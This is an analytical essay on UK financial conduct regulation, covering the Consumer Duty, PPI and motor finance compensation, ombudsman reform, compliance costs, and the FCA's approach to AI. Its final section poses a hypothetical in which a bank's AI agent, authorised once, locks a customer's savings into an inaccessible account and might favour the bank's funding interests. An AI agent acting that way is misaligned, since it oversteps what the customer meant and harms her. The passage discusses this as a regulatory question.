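Regulators often lack support for enforcement because much of the conduct they prohibit is not obviously immoral. Most people think forging a signature is wrong, but fewer have a view on whether an insurer should spend more than 6% of its premiums on claims. Black draws on the regulation scholar Christine Parker, who describes a "compliance trap" in which firms contest tough action and the regulator, lacking the political support to persist, adopts a softer approach to avoid conflict.

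Black thinks principles may make regulators especially prone to this trap. An inspector enforcing a principle has to persuade the firm to accept the regulator's interpretation, which gives the firm more to contest than a detailed rule about, for example, the size of fire doors. But detailed rules do not solve the problem on their own. Critics accused Canadian securities regulators of lax enforcement even though they had detailed rules.

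The Consumer Duty has faced some political pressure. Mondaq's *Consumer Duty Recalibrated* (2026) reports that in 2025 the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, asked the FCA to review the Duty, particularly its effect on wholesale markets. The government wanted faster economic growth, and the FCA has since proposed to narrow the Duty's scope. Even so, the number of investigations nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, which suggests that the pressure has not made the FCA reluctant to enforce.

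The paradox may instead affect which cases the FCA pursues to the end. Punishing a firm for forged signatures would take little political courage, but fining a profitable wealth manager for fees it had disclosed and its customers had agreed to pay would take more.

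## The courts, the ombudsman and compensation

Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching a Principle or the Consumer Duty. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally allows private individuals to claim damages if they lose money because a firm broke a regulator's rule, but it lets the regulator exempt particular rules. The FSA exempted all the Principles, and the FCA exempted every part of the Duty, including the detailed rules on products, price, communications and support.

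The FSA explained why customers could not sue over breaches of the Principles in a 1998 consultation paper, which the High Court judge Ouseley (2011) discusses at length in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*. It had designed the Principles to tell firms what it expected of them, not to give customers a general set of legal rights. It did not want private lawsuits to decide what the Principles meant, or to have to intervene repeatedly to defend its own interpretation. Customers could still sue under more specific rules, and the FSA sometimes copied a Principle into those rules in a weaker form. For example, Principle 7 required communication that was clear, fair and not misleading, but the corresponding insurance rule, which customers could sue under, required only "reasonable steps" to achieve this.

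The FCA's main reason for not giving customers a right to sue under the Consumer Duty was that firms needed time to adapt without the threat of lawsuits. Consumer organisations thought the threat would make firms comply. Firms said the Financial Ombudsman Service was a better route to compensation, and some wanted the FCA to rule out lawsuits permanently. The FCA left the question open, but suggested that a future right to sue might cover the rules under the four outcomes and not Principle 12 or the cross-cutting rules. That division would be sensible, because a court can more easily decide whether a bank assessed its prices than whether it acted to deliver good outcomes. In early 2023, an amendment put down in the House of Lords to start a debate would have created a duty of care that customers could enforce in court, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill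 Debate* (2023).

The exemption also closes two other routes to compensation. The industry-funded scheme that pays customers of failed firms covers only claims that a court would recognise. The FCA's power under section 404 of the 2000 Act to order compensation across an industry has the same limit, so the FCA can't use it for breaches of the Duty alone. The FCA can still require an individual firm to pay restitution.

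### How the ombudsman decides

Most customers with a complaint about unfair treatment therefore depend on the ombudsman. They must first complain to the firm and can go to the ombudsman once the firm has given its final answer or eight weeks have passed. The service is free for customers and much less formal than a court.

Under the 2000 Act, the ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". The ombudsman must take into account the law, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and, where appropriate, good industry practice at the time. The Principles count as rules for this purpose, although nobody can sue under them. The ombudsman can also consider evidence that a court would exclude, and award money for distress or inconvenience where a court might not.

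The ombudsman may depart from the law but has to explain why, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2008. A firm that followed all the relevant material should lose only in exceptional cases. The decision binds both sides if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court. A firm that loses can only seek judicial review, in which a judge checks whether the decision was lawful but does not reconsider its merits.

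The ombudsman's decisions do not formally bind it in later cases. They become a norm mainly because, under the complaint-handling rules, firms should consider the ombudsman's guidance and its decisions on similar complaints. A bank that keeps losing over the same sales script has good reason to settle the next complaint and rewrite the script. The ombudsman also publishes its general approach. In November 2008, for example, its online guide to payment protection insurance (PPI) warned firms that written information sent after a sale was unlikely to correct a salesperson's poor explanation of a policy.

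However, firms can find it hard to learn from individual decisions. Ouseley read a selection of PPI decisions that he believed were typical. These decisions referred generally to the online guide and to whether information was clear and fair, but did not clearly establish whether the firm had complied with the specific rules. A bank could learn from them that it would probably lose similar cases, but not whether it had broken a rule or only a Principle.

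### Payment protection insurance

PPI was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower could not make them, for example because of illness or unemployment. In a single-premium policy, the lender usually added the whole price to the loan. A customer who borrowed £10,000 over five years with a £2,000 premium would therefore pay interest on £12,000. If they repaid the loan after a year, they might expect four-fifths of the premium back, but many policies refunded much less.

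The product could be useful to someone with few savings and an insecure job, but some salespeople pressed customers to buy it or failed to make clear that it was optional. Others did not explain the exclusions or sold policies to people who were ineligible to claim.

The FSA took over the regulation of insurance sales in January 2005. By 2011 firms had received more than 1.5 million complaints about PPI, according to the FSA. Insurance Age's *PPI judgement welcomed by FSA but disappoints banks* reports that firms had rejected around 60% of them on average. The ombudsman upheld 89% of the PPI complaints it received in the year to March 2009. These figures suggest that firms were rejecting many good complaints. They don't show that firms were wrong about 89% of the complaints they rejected, because customers with strong cases were probably more likely to go to the ombudsman.

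In July 2008 the ombudsman's chairman wrote to the FSA's chairman that only a "tiny fraction" of those entitled to compensation had complained to the service. He thought less confident customers might never complain, while others would complain with little chance of success. He also worried that the ombudsman would seem to be acting as a regulator by deciding so many disputes about the same issues. His board wanted the FSA to find a way to deal with the whole problem.

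The FSA published its answer in August 2010, after two consultations. It sent the industry an open letter listing common failings in PPI sales and matching them to the Principles and other rules. It also listed 12 substantial flaws. If a sale had one of them, the firm should assume the customer would not have bought the policy, unless there was evidence that they would have. Firms also had to look for the causes of recurring complaints and consider compensating customers who had not complained.

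At this point, the ombudsman's individual decisions became something close to a general rule. The FSA drew on the ombudsman's experience of which sales were unfair, as well as its own evidence from supervision and PPI enforcement cases.

The FSA's measures were expected to cost the industry between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis selling* (2011). Firms eventually paid customers about £38 billion. Not all of this can be attributed to the Principles, because many of the same sales also broke detailed rules or the general law on misrepresentation. Some of the later payments also followed the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance*, which held that a lender's failure to disclose a very large commission on PPI could make its relationship with the borrower unfair under consumer credit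 legislation.

### Whether detailed rules displace a Principle

The British Bankers' Association (BBA) went to the High Court in January 2011 to have the FSA's measures declared unlawful. It first argued that if customers could not sue over the Principles, firms could not owe them compensation for breaching one. Mr Justice Ouseley disagreed and held that the exemption only stopped customers from suing. He thought the ombudsman would break the law if it decided what was fair and reasonable without considering the Principles.

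The banks' second argument matters more for other broad duties. The FSA had written detailed rules on insurance sales, after consulting on them and estimating their costs. The banks argued that these rules set out how far the FSA had chosen to apply the Principles to each subject, so a firm that obeyed the rules had done what the Principles required. They said the FSA could not later use the Principles to "contradict or augment" the rules. If it could, firms would be unable to rely on the rules when they trained their staff, and the FSA could add obligations without going through the procedure for making rules.

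One example was refunds on single-premium payment protection insurance (PPI) policies. Under the detailed rules, someone selling PPI face to face had to provide a written summary of the policy and tell the customer it was important to read it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) went further in its open letter and said that in a mainly spoken sale, the salesperson should explain important terms aloud or show them to the customer and allow time to read them. These terms could include the lack of a proportionate refund if the customer might repay the loan early.

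Ouseley accepted that this added to the detailed rules, but held it lawful. He described the Principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". The rules applied the Principles to particular situations but did not cover everything the Principles required. The FSA agreed that a Principle could not contradict a specific rule. There was no contradiction here, because a salesperson could both provide the written summary and explain the refund terms.

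He was also persuaded by the gaps the banks' argument would leave. The detailed rules did not cover what a salesperson said about a policy's advantages, so a firm could have complied with them while giving a one-sided sales pitch. The banks replied that the duty of integrity in Principle 1 would still cover the worst cases, and that the FSA could write more rules if it needed them. But having to write a rule for every sales trick would soon produce the long, inflexible rulebook that firms had complained about.

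Nemo, a lender that supported the banks, added that the FSA should have used section 404, which had more safeguards for firms. The court rejected this argument too and dismissed the challenge on all grounds. The BBA decided not to appeal, as New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011) reports.

After this judgment, a firm under a broad duty cannot assume that following the detailed rules is enough. A legislature or regulator can make it enough, but has to say so clearly. The FCA partly did this in the Consumer Duty by stating that Principle 12 requires nothing beyond the three cross-cutting rules. If Parliament placed an alignment duty above a set of technical standards, it would have to decide whether a developer that met the standards could still breach the duty. If Parliament said nothing, the 2011 judgment would not settle the question, because it interpreted one Act and one rulebook,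 but a court might well start from the same reasoning.

### Commissions on car loans

Motor finance has produced the largest compensation dispute since PPI, but its legal basis is different. Many car dealers arranged loans for customers and could choose the interest rate, and lenders paid them more commission for higher rates. Customers often did not know this, so they had no particular reason to negotiate or look for a cheaper loan.

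In December 2024 the High Court ruled that the ombudsman had been entitled to find one such arrangement unfair because the dealer and lender had not adequately disclosed it. On 1 August 2025 the Supreme Court decided three other customers' cases. It rejected their argument that car dealers owed them a fiduciary duty, a duty that would have exposed lenders to far more claims. But it found for one customer, Marcus Johnson, under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which deals with unfair relationships between lenders and borrowers. According to the FCA, the lender had acted unfairly because the commission was high and nobody had disclosed it or the dealer's contractual tie to the lender.

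The FCA based an industry-wide scheme on this ruling and established it on 30 March 2026. King & Spalding's *Updates on the FCA motor finance redress scheme* explains that lenders must presume that a relationship was unfair, and that the customer lost money, if they did not adequately disclose a relevant arrangement. The FCA estimates that 12.1 million agreements are eligible, for an average of about £830 each, according to Financial Reporter's *Tightened eligibility but higher payouts*. If 75% of eligible customers claim, it expects lenders to pay £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion in costs.

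The scheme could not have been based on the Principles alone, because section 404 requires a loss that a court could remedy. Section 140A meets this requirement. Most of the agreements also predate the Consumer Duty.

| | PPI measures of 2010 | Motor finance scheme of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the customer's claim | The Principles, detailed insurance rules and general law | Unfair relationships under section 140A |
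| Could a customer sue? | Not for breach of a Principle alone | Yes |
| Regulator's method | Rules and guidance on handling complaints | Compulsory scheme under section 404 |
| Main role of the Principles | Helping to define an unfair sale | Background to the FCA's supervision of lenders |

The boundary between the FCA's rules and consumer credit law is in dispute. The FCA took over regulating consumer credit on 1 April 2014, but the scheme covers agreements from 6 April 2007. Some firms argue that the FCA cannot use section 404 for agreements made before April 2014. According to Grant Thornton's *FCA motor finance redress scheme*, the FCA responds that unfairness under section 140A does not depend on its own rules. It nevertheless split the scheme in two at April 2014, so that a successful challenge over the older agreements would not delay payments on the newer ones.

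A section 404 scheme disadvantages some customers because, once it is in force, the ombudsman must decide complaints that fall within it under the scheme's rules instead of the broader fair-and-reasonable test. Ouseley saw this as a trade-off, since a scheme can reach people who have never complained but limits their compensation to what the law would allow.

The lending arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole have challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal, as has Consumer Voice, a group that helps consumers claim compensation, according to the FCA's *Legal challenge documents*. Mercedes-Benz accuses the FCA of assuming that the commissions were harmful and working backwards to justify that assumption, according to Realtid's *Räknefel stoppar Barclays utbetalningar till miljontals bilköpare*. Consumer Voice thinks the scheme leaves drivers "out of pocket", City AM's *Motor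 finance* reports. Most large lenders did not join the challenge, though some worried about paying customers who had lost nothing. MPA's *Payments could be pushed back to 2027 or later* names Lloyds, Barclays, Santander and Close Brothers among those that stayed out.

In July 2026 the tribunal suspended parts of the scheme, so lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends. The tribunal will hear the challenges from 16 February to 3 March 2027. If the FCA wins and nobody appeals, it expects payments in 2027, but otherwise they could come in 2028 or later, according to ABC Money's *FCA sets rules for car finance settlement offers* (2026).

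Barclays Partner Finance decided in November not to wait and offered settlements to some customers who had complained. The FCA supported such offers if they were at least as generous as the scheme. A customer who accepted would keep the money even if the FCA lost, but could not ask for more later or take the offer to the ombudsman.

On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when designing the compensation formula, and asked Barclays to pause its offers. The formula estimates what customers overpaid on agreements made since April 2014 by reducing their interest rate by 17%, so a rate of 10% becomes 8.3%. The FCA thinks the mistake changes average compensation by less than £10 per agreement, according to LBC's *Motor finance redress set for more delays as FCA admits calculation errors*. But even a small correction could matter to customers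 near the minimum loss needed to qualify. Auto Express' *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* reports that Consumer Voice says early indications are that 17% is too low, and wants to know whether lenders must revisit letters telling customers they are owed nothing.

### Whether firms are paying for later expectations

The banks went to court over PPI partly because they objected to the FSA and the ombudsman applying new, consumer-friendly rules to old sales, according to Retail Banker International. Karen Brown wrote in the trade press that she thought the FSA had won the right to apply high-level principles retrospectively. Lenders have made a similar complaint about motor finance. Locksley Law's *Latest on Legal Challenges to FCA Motor Finance Redress* describes concern that the FCA's first version of the redress scheme departed from the legal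 standards that applied when customers took out their loans.

The banks had a reasonable complaint about some PPI sales. On refunds, the FSA had earlier asked firms to consider whether the terms were a significant limitation, and later told them they should disclose the terms whenever they were likely to matter to the customer. A firm that had put the terms in its written summary and told customers to read it might honestly have thought it had done enough. But no firm needed the open letter to know that it should not sell insurance to people who could never claim. The Principles had applied to these sales since 2005, and the Handbook had always included a warning that the Principles could require more than the detailed rules.

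In motor finance, the FCA says lenders broke laws and regulations in force at the time. The scheme covers agreements from 6 April 2007, the day section 140A came into force, so the section applied throughout the period. But "unfair" is no more precise in an Act of Parliament than in a regulator's Principle, and the Supreme Court didn't explain how it applied to these commissions until 2025. Basing compensation on legislation therefore doesn't remove the problem of hindsight, though it gives independent judges the final say on what "unfair" means.

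Hindsight is also less objectionable in compensation than in fines. When a customer has lost money, either the customer or the firm must bear the loss, and the firm designed the sale and profited from it. Nobody has to bear a fine that a regulator decides not to impose on a firm that had no fair warning. This argument is weaker when the customer lost nothing, so rules that presume a loss need a way to correct for such cases. The PPI rules let firms show evidence that the customer would have bought the policy anyway, and the FCA expects to cap payouts in around a third of motor finance cases.

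If the tribunal strikes down the motor finance scheme, customers can still complain or sue under section 140A, and the FCA estimates that dealing with their claims individually would cost lenders over £6 billion more. But many people would not claim, as the ombudsman's chairman warned about PPI, and those who used a law firm or claims company could lose up to 36% of their compensation in fees. Customers would have no claim in court if a firm had breached only a Principle.

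### The government's reform of the ombudsman

Firms have long complained that the ombudsman can act as a second regulator. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changing the fair-and-reasonable test so that the ombudsman would have to find in favour of a firm that had complied with the relevant FCA rules. If it was unclear how the rules applied, the ombudsman would have to ask the FCA. The Treasury also proposed a general ten-year limit for bringing complaints, with room for exceptions.

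This would give firms more certainty, but perhaps less than they hope. The Principles are FCA rules, so unless Parliament excluded them, a firm that had followed every detailed rule could still lose for breaching Principle 12. The main change would be that the FCA's interpretation of the Principle would prevail, whereas at present an ombudsman can decide that a firm acted unfairly even if the FCA would disagree. This should make decisions more consistent, but it would remove an independent check on a regulator that had misread its own rules or been slow to notice a problem.

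The ten-year limit would help firms that no longer have records of old sales. It could also shut out customers who had no way of knowing they had been harmed. Someone who took out a car loan in 2007 and learned about the dealer's commission in 2024 would be too late to complain to the ombudsman, unless an exception applied.

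## Effects on customers and costs to firms

Compensation shows that a firm harmed its customers, often many years earlier. It is harder to establish whether a broad duty prevents harm, but after the 2008 financial crisis many people thought it did not. According to Black, principles-based regulation, which firms and regulators had seen as the solution they were looking for, now looked like the source of the problem.

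The FSA had tied its reputation so closely to principles that it had to carry out what Black calls a "product recall". It began to describe itself as an outcomes-focused regulator, but it kept all eleven Principles and did not change the character of its rulebook.

### What the crisis tested

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, suffered a run in September 2007, and the government nationalised it the following February. The FSA had meant to keep a "close and continuous" watch on the bank. Black reports that the monitoring was in fact remote and irregular, while the FSA as a whole assumed that far more was going on. Detailed rules would not have helped much if nobody was checking whether the bank followed them.

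Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, told MPs in February 2009 that regulators in several countries had believed that markets corrected themselves and that managers were the best judges of their own firms' risks. As a result, he said, supervisors checked a bank's procedures and reporting lines but did not question its strategy. He also described political pressure for lighter regulation.

These were failures to supervise solvency, meaning a bank's ability to pay what it owes. A bank can offer savers good rates and clear information and still collapse because it relied on short-term borrowing, while a solvent bank can make some of its profit by mis-selling insurance. Black describes a "twin-track approach" before the crisis, in which the FSA looked at outcomes for retail customers through Treating Customers Fairly but left wholesale firms much more to themselves. Payment protection insurance,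 which eventually cost firms about £38 billion in compensation, is therefore much better evidence of how well the FSA protected customers than the banking crisis is.

Black points out that detailed rules did little better than principles in the crisis, but they were already so out of favour with scholars of regulation that few expected them to do well. This is only a limited defence of principles, because if both kinds of rule failed, the choice between them may not have mattered much.

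The Canadian law professor Cristie Ford is more optimistic in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010). She argues that the crisis showed how much damage regulators can do under any system by leaving firms alone. Firms and regulators work out what principles mean through discussion, and if the regulators do not take part sceptically, firms end up regulating themselves. She thinks principles-based regulation needs regulators who have enough expert staff and reliable information, understand better how complexity affects markets, and are more independent from the industry. She would still consider bright-line rules for some subjects, such as how much capital a bank must hold.

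Ford had supported principles-based regulation before the crisis, and her argument could make the approach impossible to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on weak supervision. But people can check her conditions before anything goes wrong, for example by counting a regulator's staff and asking what data they receive.

The FSA strengthened its supervision after the crisis. It increased its supervisory staff by 30%, and between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential jobs at firms and rejected 25. But much of the new effort went into solvency. The FSA had previously split its resources about 60:40 between its conduct and solvency divisions, and officials told Black that it had reversed the proportions.

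### Savings rates after July 2023

A good test of the Consumer Duty would compare customers it protects with similar customers it does not. Unprotected customers are hard to find because the Duty took effect across retail finance on the same day and 95% of UK adults have a day-to-day bank account. Most of the evidence therefore compares customers' outcomes before and after the Duty took effect, when other things were changing too.

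Savings accounts provide the biggest number. In its June 2026 consultation paper, the FCA gave them as an example of how it uses the Duty to improve outcomes, and put the benefit at an estimated £4 billion a year in extra interest on easy-access accounts. The estimate goes back to an update on cash savings that the FCA (2024) published in September 2024, which included these average rates:

| | July 2023 | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
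|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-access deposits | 1.66% | 1.96% | 2.03% | 2.12% | 2.11% |
| Fixed-term and notice deposits | 2.94% | 3.37% | 3.71% | 3.84% | 3.96% |
| Bank of England base rate | 5% | 5.25% | 5.25% | 5.25% | 5.25% |

Savers had about £909 billion in easy-access accounts. An increase of 0.45 percentage points on that amount is worth £4.1 billion a year, so the FCA seems to have counted the whole increase, including any part that banks would have made without the Duty.

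Banks would probably have raised savings rates somewhat even without the Consumer Duty. The base rate had climbed steeply since late 2021, and it rose by another quarter of a point just after the Duty took effect. Banks often take time to pass such increases on to savers. Fixed-term rates rose by more than twice as much as easy-access rates, probably in part because old deals from a period of lower rates were expiring. The FCA thought the continued rise in savings rates suggested that competition was having an effect.

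The FCA was also pressing banks directly. In July 2023 it published a 14-point action plan on savings. It required the firms with the lowest rates to submit their fair value assessments by the end of August, and promised "robust action" by the end of the year against any that could not justify their rates. It later ran a marketing campaign to persuade savers to switch. Two-thirds of the increase in easy-access rates came in the first two months, when the Duty, the action plan and the higher base rate were all new.

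The action plan was partly an effect of the Duty, because it called for assessments that the Duty required. But a regulator determined to raise savings rates could have written to nine large banks without a new principle.

The FCA's figures contain a rough comparison group. The Duty applied to open accounts (those still on sale) from 31 July 2023 and to closed accounts a year later. At the nine largest providers, the median rate rose by 0.5 percentage points on open accounts and 0.4 points on closed ones. If the closed accounts show what would have happened without the Duty, it added about 0.1 percentage points. Even on the full £909 billion, that would be about £0.9 billion a year.

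This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Banks knew that the Duty would soon cover closed accounts and may have raised those rates early, which would make the comparison understate the Duty's effect. But banks might have raised rates faster on open accounts even without the Duty, because they use those accounts to attract new savers, and the comparison would then overstate the effect. The FCA's figures are also rounded, which matters when the difference between them is so small.

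A year into the Duty, the largest firms still generally paid less than the market average on standard easy-access accounts. The FCA read the nine providers' value assessments for their lowest-paying accounts on sale and found that many tended to justify prices the firm had already set. Some did not compare the account's rate with those of other accounts, or compared it only with those of other low payers. The FCA also found accounts that paid a higher rate only if customers renewed a bonus every year, which most did not do. The assessment did not describe this as a problem.

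Under the action plan, the FCA was to analyse firms' easy-access rates every six months. It dropped the analysis in September 2024 because, it said, savers could use comparison websites and best-buy tables. That is reasonable for someone looking for a new account, but these websites concentrate on accounts that people can still open. It is now harder to find out what happened to customers in accounts closed to new savers.

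### Surveys, complaints and withdrawn products

The FCA says it has seen a positive impact on consumer confidence since the Duty began. Its regular Financial Lives survey found in 2024 that 26.4 million UK adults, or 48%, had characteristics of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience. A survey like this can show whether people feel better treated than they did a few years earlier, but it can't easily show why, because inflation, mortgage rates and wages also affect how people feel about their bank.

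Complaint numbers are even harder to interpret. The Duty requires firms to remove unreasonable barriers to complaining, so a firm that complies may receive more complaints. A fall might mean that customers are happier, or that they have given up complaining.

*FCA Review*, a note by the law firm CMS on the regulator's recent work on products and services, reports that the FCA similarly criticised firms for relying too much on complaints, since an absence of complaints does not necessarily mean good outcomes. Some firms also could not show whether changes to their products had made customers better off.

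According to A&O Shearman, another law firm, the FCA's July 2026 review of outcomes monitoring found weak links between the figures firms collect, such as conversion rates, and what happens to customers. A second note by CMS adds that firms collected management information but could not show how it helped them make decisions. Neither summary gives the number of firms with these faults. The FCA depends on firms for much of its evidence about customers, so faults in their monitoring also make it harder to judge the Duty.

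The number of products that firms withdraw also wouldn't show whether customers were better off, because it would include both bad deals and useful products. When insurers paused sales of GAP insurance and some returned with much lower commission, customers lost access to a bad deal. But if a firm withdraws a useful product because its lawyers can't say whether the price is "reasonable", customers lose something they wanted. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need to know what each product offered and what its former customers bought instead.

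### What compliance costs

In December 2021, before making the final rules, the FCA used a standard model to estimate the Duty's continuing costs. It updated the estimates to 2026 prices for its June 2026 consultation, and classified firms by the annual fee they pay it. The last column below shows the number of firms multiplied by the cost per firm.

| Size of firm | Number of firms | Annual cost per firm | Annual cost for the whole group |
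|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 241 | £29,200 to £57,300 | £7 million to £14 million |
| Medium | 1,317 | £20,300 to £39,700 | £27 million to £52 million |
| Small | 34,450 | £900 to £2,400 | £31 million to £83 million |

In total, firms would spend between £65 million and £149 million a year. This includes work on products, prices, communications, customer support and monitoring, but not the one-off cost of preparing for the Duty.

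These are forecasts by the body that wanted to introduce the rules, and some look low. A large bank would have to assess dozens of products, monitor results for different groups of customers and prepare an annual report for its board, all for about the cost of employing one person. The figure covers only additional work, and some large firms already did much of what was required, but it is still hard to believe as an average.

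The FCA's estimates also assume that firms would apply the Duty as the regulator intended. They therefore leave out the cost firms complain about most, which is what they spend out of caution or because they have misunderstood the rules.

These costs are not directly comparable with the £4 billion in extra interest. Most of that money moved from banks to savers, so it is a gain for savers but not for the economy as a whole, whereas compliance costs use up staff time that firms could have spent on something else. The transfer may still be worthwhile, especially if the banks were exploiting customers who never switch.

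### Too much compliance, and too little

The FCA accepts part of the industry's complaint. It says some firms, particularly in wholesale markets and complex distribution chains, have applied the Duty "more widely, and more intensively, than intended". A firm that never deals with the public may spend time proving the Duty does not apply to it. Other firms repeat monitoring that another firm in the chain has already done, or feel they must police their business partners. The FCA has also seen board reports that "look disproportionate".

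The FCA's evidence comes mainly from firms, trade bodies, its own advisory panels and what its supervisors have seen. Firms have an interest in lighter regulation, so their complaints are weak evidence of how much money they waste. But a regulator has little reason to exaggerate the problems its own rules have caused, which makes the FCA's admission more persuasive, even though ministers were pressing it to help the industry.

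In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee published *Growing pains: clarity and culture change required* (UK Parliament, *FCA and PRA's secondary competitiveness and growth objective*). The inquiry examined how the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the solvency of banks and insurers, were meeting their secondary objective of supporting growth and international competitiveness. The Duty was therefore only part of a wider argument that regulators should be clearer and change their culture. Peers debated the report on 11 March 2026 (Hansard, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)*, 2026).

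Schwarcz predicted this kind of caution, but Gilad found little of it under Treating Customers Fairly. Caution may have been more common under the Duty because it cost firms less. Wholesale firms could write longer reports, whereas a bank in 2006 would have had to give up profitable insurance sales.

This would also explain how a single regime can produce both too much compliance and too little. Researchers from University College London and the University of Warwick interviewed practitioners for a charity, and Fairbanking (2023) reported the results in October. The practitioners were working hard to implement the Duty but were not seeking customers' views. Their beliefs about what the FCA required influenced them most, and they had little motivation to go further. One said that doing more than the minimum would reduce returns for shareholders. The interviews took place very early in the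 Duty's life, so attitudes may have changed since. However, the value assessments for savings accounts had a similar fault. The banks had done the paperwork, but many had used it to defend their existing rates.

Uncertainty can also lead firms to do less than the regulator wants. The Duty does not cover some investments with a minimum purchase of £50,000. The FCA thinks some firms may have combined smaller investments to reach the threshold, and it plans to clarify that each investment by each customer must meet it.

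### Narrowing the Duty's scope

After the Chancellor raised wholesale firms' concerns in her annual Mansion House speech in July 2025, the FCA promised to consult on changes to the Duty. It published its proposals in June 2026.

The FCA considered simply issuing more guidance. Firms said this would not be enough, because they were worried about breaching broad rules and wanted clearer lines in the rules themselves. Black had predicted that firms would demand clearer rules if they feared punishment for guessing wrong. Here they did so before the FCA had imposed any penalties under the Duty.

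The FCA did not give firms everything they wanted. It considered replacing "material influence" with a simpler test, such as whether a firm makes decisions or has substantive control within the distribution chain. This would have spared firms some repeated assessments of whether the Duty applied to them. The FCA decided against it because firms had already settled on a working interpretation of "material influence", and many would have had to start again. It also worried that a yes-or-no test would encourage box-ticking.

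The FCA also rejected exemptions for firms already subject to similar product design rules. Exemptions would have given firms the most certainty, but it thought they would weaken protection across the retail investment market and might remove an important basis for supervision and enforcement.

Some people in the industry wanted the FCA to exclude wholesale firms and hold responsible only the firm that sells to the customer. The FCA refused because it thought this could undermine confidence and accountability along the chain. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, wanted clear accountability in long distribution chains so that customers know whom to approach for compensation. The FCA says its changes will help with this, and that its advisory panels generally supported its aims.

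The FCA expects firms to spend between £35.6 million and £106 million adapting to the changes, with a central estimate of £92.1 million, of which £12.7 million is for reading and understanding them. It did not estimate total savings, because these depend on how firms apply the Duty now and how they respond to the changes. Instead, it calculated that the changes would pay for themselves if they saved about £11 million a year, or £300 per firm, which it described as relatively modest.

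For most firms, £300 is not a small saving. About 96% of firms subject to the Duty are small, and on the FCA's lower estimate each spends only £900 a year on compliance. If small firms saved nothing, the large and medium-sized ones would have to save about £7,000 each. That is possible, especially for wholesale firms that have been doing far more than the FCA intended. The test is also demanding, because the £92.1 million is calculated as if every firm will review and change its procedures, while many will probably leave them alone.

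### Which claims the data support

The evidence supports the claim that the Duty gave the FCA a useful way to press firms on prices. Savers and GAP insurance buyers probably gained something from that pressure. Without a better comparison, the FCA cannot fairly credit the Duty with the whole £4 billion. Its broader claim that the Duty improved firms' conduct needs more support than examples from markets where the FCA intervened.

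Critics can fairly say that the Duty has caused some wholesale firms to do unnecessary work, but they can't say how much. Firms' poor monitoring of retail customers does not show that the Duty has failed those customers, because a firm without good evidence may still be treating its customers well. The firms that failed the FSA's test in 2008 may also have been treating their customers well.

The FCA has promised to review how firms have implemented the Duty and whether it is having the intended effect. If the new rules go ahead in 2027, many overseas customers would lose the Duty's protection while UK customers of the same firms kept it. For the review, researchers could check whether prices and service for the two groups then diverged. They would have to allow for foreign regulation and other differences between the groups, but this would still be better than comparing savings rates before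 and after July 2023. But so far the FCA has excluded customers outside the UK from its cost-benefit analysis, and it has no plans to evaluate the changes separately.

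## How the Consumer Duty is applied to AI in finance

The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI. When a bank uses a chatbot to answer complaints, the FCA expects it to meet the same obligations as if its staff had written the replies. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI but proposed no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA's approach is probably the closest existing test of applying a broad legal duty to AI without a technical standard.

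The Consumer Duty is only beginning to be tested on AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 respondents to a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA used AI. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which can produce text and also take actions such as making a payment. But most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. So in most cases so far, an employee has stood between the AI and the customer.

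### Why there are no AI rules

The main argument for relying on existing rules is that they last as technology changes, which was also one of the FSA's reasons for preferring principles. The Consumer Duty applies whether a bank uses a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI agent. Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director of the FCA, led a review of AI in retail finance for its board. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) notes that more than 20 frontier models came out after he started in late 2025, and he does not think anyone should rush to write rules.

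The FCA also relies on the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a firm. The FCA must approve these executives, and a formal statement lists their responsibilities. Each must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. If an AI system makes a harmful decision, the bank therefore can't claim that nobody was in charge of the system.

In November 2026 the FCA's web page *Our approach to Agentic AI* explained how these obligations apply to AI agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand its autonomy and risks and can control those risks "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face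 Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Possible sanctions include fines and bans on individuals.

### A bank's agent moves a customer's savings

An agent could help the many savers who never switch accounts. Mills estimates that low-interest accounts hold £300 billion. But an agent that moves money can cause losses that a comparison website cannot.

Suppose that a bank offers an agent that moves customers' money between the bank's own accounts. A customer with £10,000 in an easy-access account tells it that she wants a better rate but may have to replace her boiler this winter. She authorises it once, and it then acts without asking her again. In October it moves £9,000 into a one-year account that pays two percentage points more and does not allow withdrawals. The boiler fails in December, and she puts £2,500 on a credit card at 24% a year. She now earns an extra £15 a month on her savings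 and pays about £50 a month on the card. (The figures are invented.)

To act in good faith, the bank should not say that the agent searches the whole market if the agent considers only the bank's own products. The bank also has to make sure that the agent does not favour the bank's interests. For example, the bank might profit from an agent that recommends fixed-term deposits too readily, because they give it more predictable funding.

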